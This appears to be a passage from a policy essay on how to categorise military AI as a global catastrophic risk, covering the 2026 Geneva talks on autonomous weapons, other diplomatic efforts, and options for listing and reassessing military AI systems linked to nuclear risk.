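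The historical argument about fear also supports narrower categories. Governments banned biological weapons but not vaccines or most laboratory research, and nuclear treaties limited particular missiles and warheads. Fear may have created the political support, but negotiators still had to define which activities had to stop. Alarm can also backfire, since a government that believes military AI could decide its survival has another reason to get it first. Kritski and Almeida observe that the US and Chinese governments both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but neither is prepared to slow down.

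The Foundation's wording, "AI in military decision-making", partly avoids these objections. It excludes engine inspection and flight simulators, and it fits Garcia's argument about speed. But it still covers software that schedules fuel deliveries, and it fits poorly with a self-copying cyber agent or an underwater drone that follows missile submarines, since neither has to advise anyone. Garcia does not keep to this wording either. Her conclusion warns about what "military AI" could do if governments fail to control it.

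An entry on "AI that informs decisions about using force against nuclear-armed states" would fit the evidence better. It would cover most of the serious dangers that Garcia describes and exclude fuel deliveries. It could reasonably go on a list of global catastrophic risks if the list identified it as a contributor to nuclear war. It would leave out autonomous weapons used for mass killing, which need their own entry if they belong on the list at all.

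### How diplomats sort applications

Governments have sorted military AI in several ways, but none of their main efforts ranks applications by how much they add to the risk of a catastrophe.

The longest-running talks, held in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, are about autonomous weapons. The convention has five protocols, each with rules for a specific category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). UN guidance defines autonomous weapons by the absence of human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Read literally, that description covers a ship's anti-missile gun but not missile-warning software or the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

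In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the text did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was good enough to start negotiations. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for such negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

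The decision lay with the convention's review conference in November, where any one of the 128 member states could block an agreement. Løvold (2026) describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the diplomats had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions.

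The convention's expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's task since 2023 had been to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The change is small because the group will now draft the instrument itself, but the instrument's nature is still undecided.

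A more alarming label would probably not have changed the result. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Pope Leo XIV and many campaign groups had already presented the issue as existential, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). One conference is weak evidence against Kritski and Almeida, since nuclear arms control took decades. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty, and fear may have helped persuade some of them.

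Other efforts cover military AI much more broadly. In November 2024, according to Garcia, 165 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain and two voted against. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which middle powers and small states have led since 2023, also cover the whole field. So does the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed. The summits and the declaration set out voluntary principles, with no penalty for states that ignore them. The declaration does single out some applications. Its supporters promise that senior officials will oversee "high-consequence applications", including weapons, but each state decides for itself which other applications qualify.

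| Effort | What it covers | Missile-warning software? | Chatbot that writes intelligence reports? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks | Autonomous weapons | No | No | Undecided |
| 2024 General Assembly resolution | All military AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2025 General Assembly resolution | AI in nuclear command | Yes | Probably not | No |
| REAIM summits | All military AI | Yes | Yes | No |
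| Political declaration | All military AI, with closer oversight of some uses | Yes | Yes | No |

The only effort in the table that might produce binding rules therefore leaves out most of the applications that could contribute to a nuclear war. This is reasonable for diplomats who want to protect civilians from machines that choose their own targets, but even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about false warnings or false intelligence.

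### One label, a list or a duty to assess

Suppose an army has 1,000 AI tools, five of which could seriously increase the risk of nuclear war, and its experts can examine 50 tools thoroughly each year. If all 1,000 carry the same label and the experts choose at random, they will find one of the five about every four years. Real experts would start with missile warning, but they would be relying on their own list instead of the label.

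A government could write such a list. It might include software that assesses missile warnings, AI that tracks a rival's missile submarines or mobile launchers, cyber agents that could enter nuclear networks, and cheap, mobile weapons that choose human targets. A list is clear enough to put into law, and it would not cover the spare-parts software.

Lists are much harder to enforce between rivals. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Foreign inspectors have no comparable instrument for telling which job an AI program is doing.

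A list also misses whatever its writers did not foresee. Someone writing a list in 2023 might well have left out office chatbots like the one in the Chinese ship case. International lists change especially slowly. For example, the newest protocol to the Geneva convention dates from 2003. Suppliers could also keep a targeting tool off a list by describing it as a database.

Under the third option, armed forces would have to assess every system before using it. Most states already have a similar duty for weapons, because a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. That check is too narrow for this purpose. It would not cover a chatbot, which is not a weapon, and a lawful sonar system could pass it and still make a nuclear rival fear for its submarines.

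Requiring an assessment of each system would catch some unexpected risks that a list misses, but the armed forces that want a system would often assess it themselves. Maas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many armed forces had no clear ethical or safety standards for buying and developing AI. Assessing each system separately would also miss effects that arise only from many systems together, such as China's reaction to the 300 American tools.

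A government could combine the second and third options. It could require independent approval for everything on a short list, give every other tool a brief check, and review all of them together once a year for shared flaws and their likely effect on rivals. If the brief check took two hours, checking 1,000 tools would take 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. Even if the list and the checks missed one of the five dangerous tools, the experts could examine the other four in the first year.

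This would still miss uses that nobody reports. An analyst who pastes intelligence into a chatbot probably doesn't think of it as introducing a new military system. Software that marked AI-written text in official reports would catch some of these cases, but not those where the analyst had retyped the text.

Rival states could also compare their lists and assessment methods without revealing the systems themselves. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, but they see promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Comparing methods would be a modest measure of this kind and would begin to supply the shared risk framework that Garcia finds missing.

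### When to assess a system again

An assessment can go out of date while the software stays exactly the same. Six kinds of change should trigger a new one.

| Change | Example | Why the old assessment may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New connection | Depot software starts inspecting vehicles that carry nuclear missiles | A repeated fault could weaken the country's second strike |
| Wider authority | A tool that suggested targets starts assigning weapons to them | Fewer people can stop a mistake |
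| New adversary | Forces facing China adopt a targeting tool first used against Iran | A mistaken strike could hit nuclear forces |
| New model or data | A supplier replaces the language model behind a chatbot | Earlier tests were of a different system |
| Lost check | Analysts stop reading the original documents | A false report can reach commanders unnoticed |
| More copies | Every warning centre installs the same classifier | Sensors that seem independent can fail together |

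An AI system can gain authority without any official decision. Suppose 5 per cent of a targeting tool's suggestions are wrong, and its operators once rejected about 5 per cent of all suggestions. If they now reject only 1 per cent, they are accepting at least four out of five errors, although the rules still require a person to decide. Armed forces should therefore record how often operators overrule a system and reassess it if that rate falls sharply. A new test would show whether the tool has improved, in which case the fall may be harmless.

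A new adversary is harder to plan for, because a war can begin overnight and commanders will want every tool they have. They could assess a targeting tool in advance against each nuclear-armed state it might be used against, and keep it out of any conflict it hasn't been assessed for. Changes in the other country can also make a tool more dangerous. If a rival adopts launch on warning, a drone that follows its submarines becomes more dangerous, even though the drone's owner has changed nothing. Intelligence agencies would probably notice the new policy, but the office that approved the drone might not hear of it.

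Since all these triggers depend on someone noticing a change, approval for the most dangerous applications should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year. For missile warning, however, switching off a system because its approval has lapsed could be more dangerous than leaving it on. The armed forces would need to keep the older system working, and crews trained to use it, so that they could safely switch back.
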